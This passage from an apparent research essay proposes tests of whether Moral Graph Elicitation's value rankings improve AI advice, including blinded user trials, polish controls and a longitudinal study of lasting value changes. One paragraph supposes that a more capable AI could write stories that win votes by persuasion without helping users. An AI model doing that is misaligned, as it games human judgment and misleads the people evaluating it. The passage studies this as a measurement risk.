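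The closest the trial came to this was a group of 60 participants who had had or considered an abortion. They knew what the decision was like, but Klingefjord and colleagues didn't select them for having lived by two competing values or compare their judgments of the stories with other people's.

### Advice without labels

A developer ultimately wants to know whether the ranking improves a model's advice. To test this, researchers would pick contexts where the top-ranked value differs from the one with the most votes, then build two versions of the same model, one guided by each value. They would give people with real problems advice from one version without telling them which.

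Users should judge the advice twice, because immediate ratings mostly show whether it was pleasant to read. After a month, they could say whether they followed it, how things turned out and whether they would want such advice again. Experienced outsiders, such as family counsellors, could also rate both versions without knowing where they came from.

Users might prefer the advice guided by the top-ranked value simply because it was better written, so the researchers would need a third version with the same polish but no values card. Hitzig and colleagues used this kind of control when they had a model revise the crowd's favourite answer by adding participants' criteria. For comparison, the model also made the same number of revisions aimed only at helpfulness and clarity.

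If the version guided by the top-ranked value won, and was still ahead a month later, that would be good evidence that the ranking is useful. If the most-voted value did as well or better, a developer would have no practical reason to build a moral graph. If the top-ranked value lost only in the first ratings, that would be weaker evidence against the ranking, because wise advice can be unwelcome at first.

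This test would also help detect stories that have become good only at winning votes. Cronbach and Meehl cite a similar distinction about coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test is measuring something real, but if only the scores rise, it isn't. If a more capable AI wrote stories that won larger majorities, but the advice based on them helped users no more than before, the larger majorities would be evidence of better persuasion.

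Other projects have compared models trained on different principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used a range of benchmarks to compare a model trained on principles from a representative sample of American adults with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each of their two lists. The two versions did almost equally well on a broad exam, with 62.4% and 62.1% correct, and on a test of social bias. But on 100 provocative prompts, the model trained on the newer list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other.

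A change of principles can greatly affect a model's advice without affecting its benchmark scores, so people need to look at the advice itself. Bell and colleagues did the judging themselves because they considered many of the prompts too toxic to show to paid participants. Researchers could use outside judges for questions about homework.

MGE hasn't had such a test. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph, but expected to find out soon. The documentation for *WiseLLama-8B*, which the Meaning Alignment Institute later released, reports no comparison with users. Klingefjord had planned to pay people to evaluate a model as part of the *Wise AI* grant, but his final report on the grant gives no results. His project plan describes a tool that compares two ways of responding to a moral situation and automatically decides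 which is wiser. The tool is quick and cheap, but its verdicts need validating as much as the voters' do.

### Do wise changes last?

The slowest test comes closest to MGE's definition of wisdom, because it checks whether people still need their old value. If voters can recognise gains in wisdom, people should return to their old values less often after changes that voters judged wiser than after other changes.

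Researchers could interview 1,000 people about their values every six months and keep each values card. When someone's values changed, strangers would read what the person had said before and after, and judge whether the person had become wiser. Nobody would have to rely on memory, because each statement would have been recorded when it was made. The strangers also wouldn't know what happened next, so the outcome couldn't influence their judgment.

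If within two years people reversed 15% of the changes that strangers had called wise and 40% of the others, the strangers' judgments would have predicted very well which changes last. About 50 changes of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference this large. If one person in ten changed a relevant value each year, 1,000 people would provide enough changes in the first year. If people reversed both kinds equally often, the strangers' judgments would not have helped the developer predict which changes last.

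Wisdom judgments could appear to predict which value changes last only because of the values' popularity. Someone who adopts a widely admired value gets encouragement from friends, and may keep it for that reason. Researchers should therefore compare changes towards equally popular values and see whether the judgments still predict which ones last.

A change can also last for bad reasons. The woman whose family took her out of school may never again want an education, and a person in a controlling marriage may go on valuing obedience for decades. Counting reversals can't separate these cases from the endorsed changes that Edelman and colleagues want to identify. So at the end of the study, the researchers would also have to tell people what seemed to have caused the change and give them the best case for the old value, in varying order, and then ask whether they still stood by the new one.
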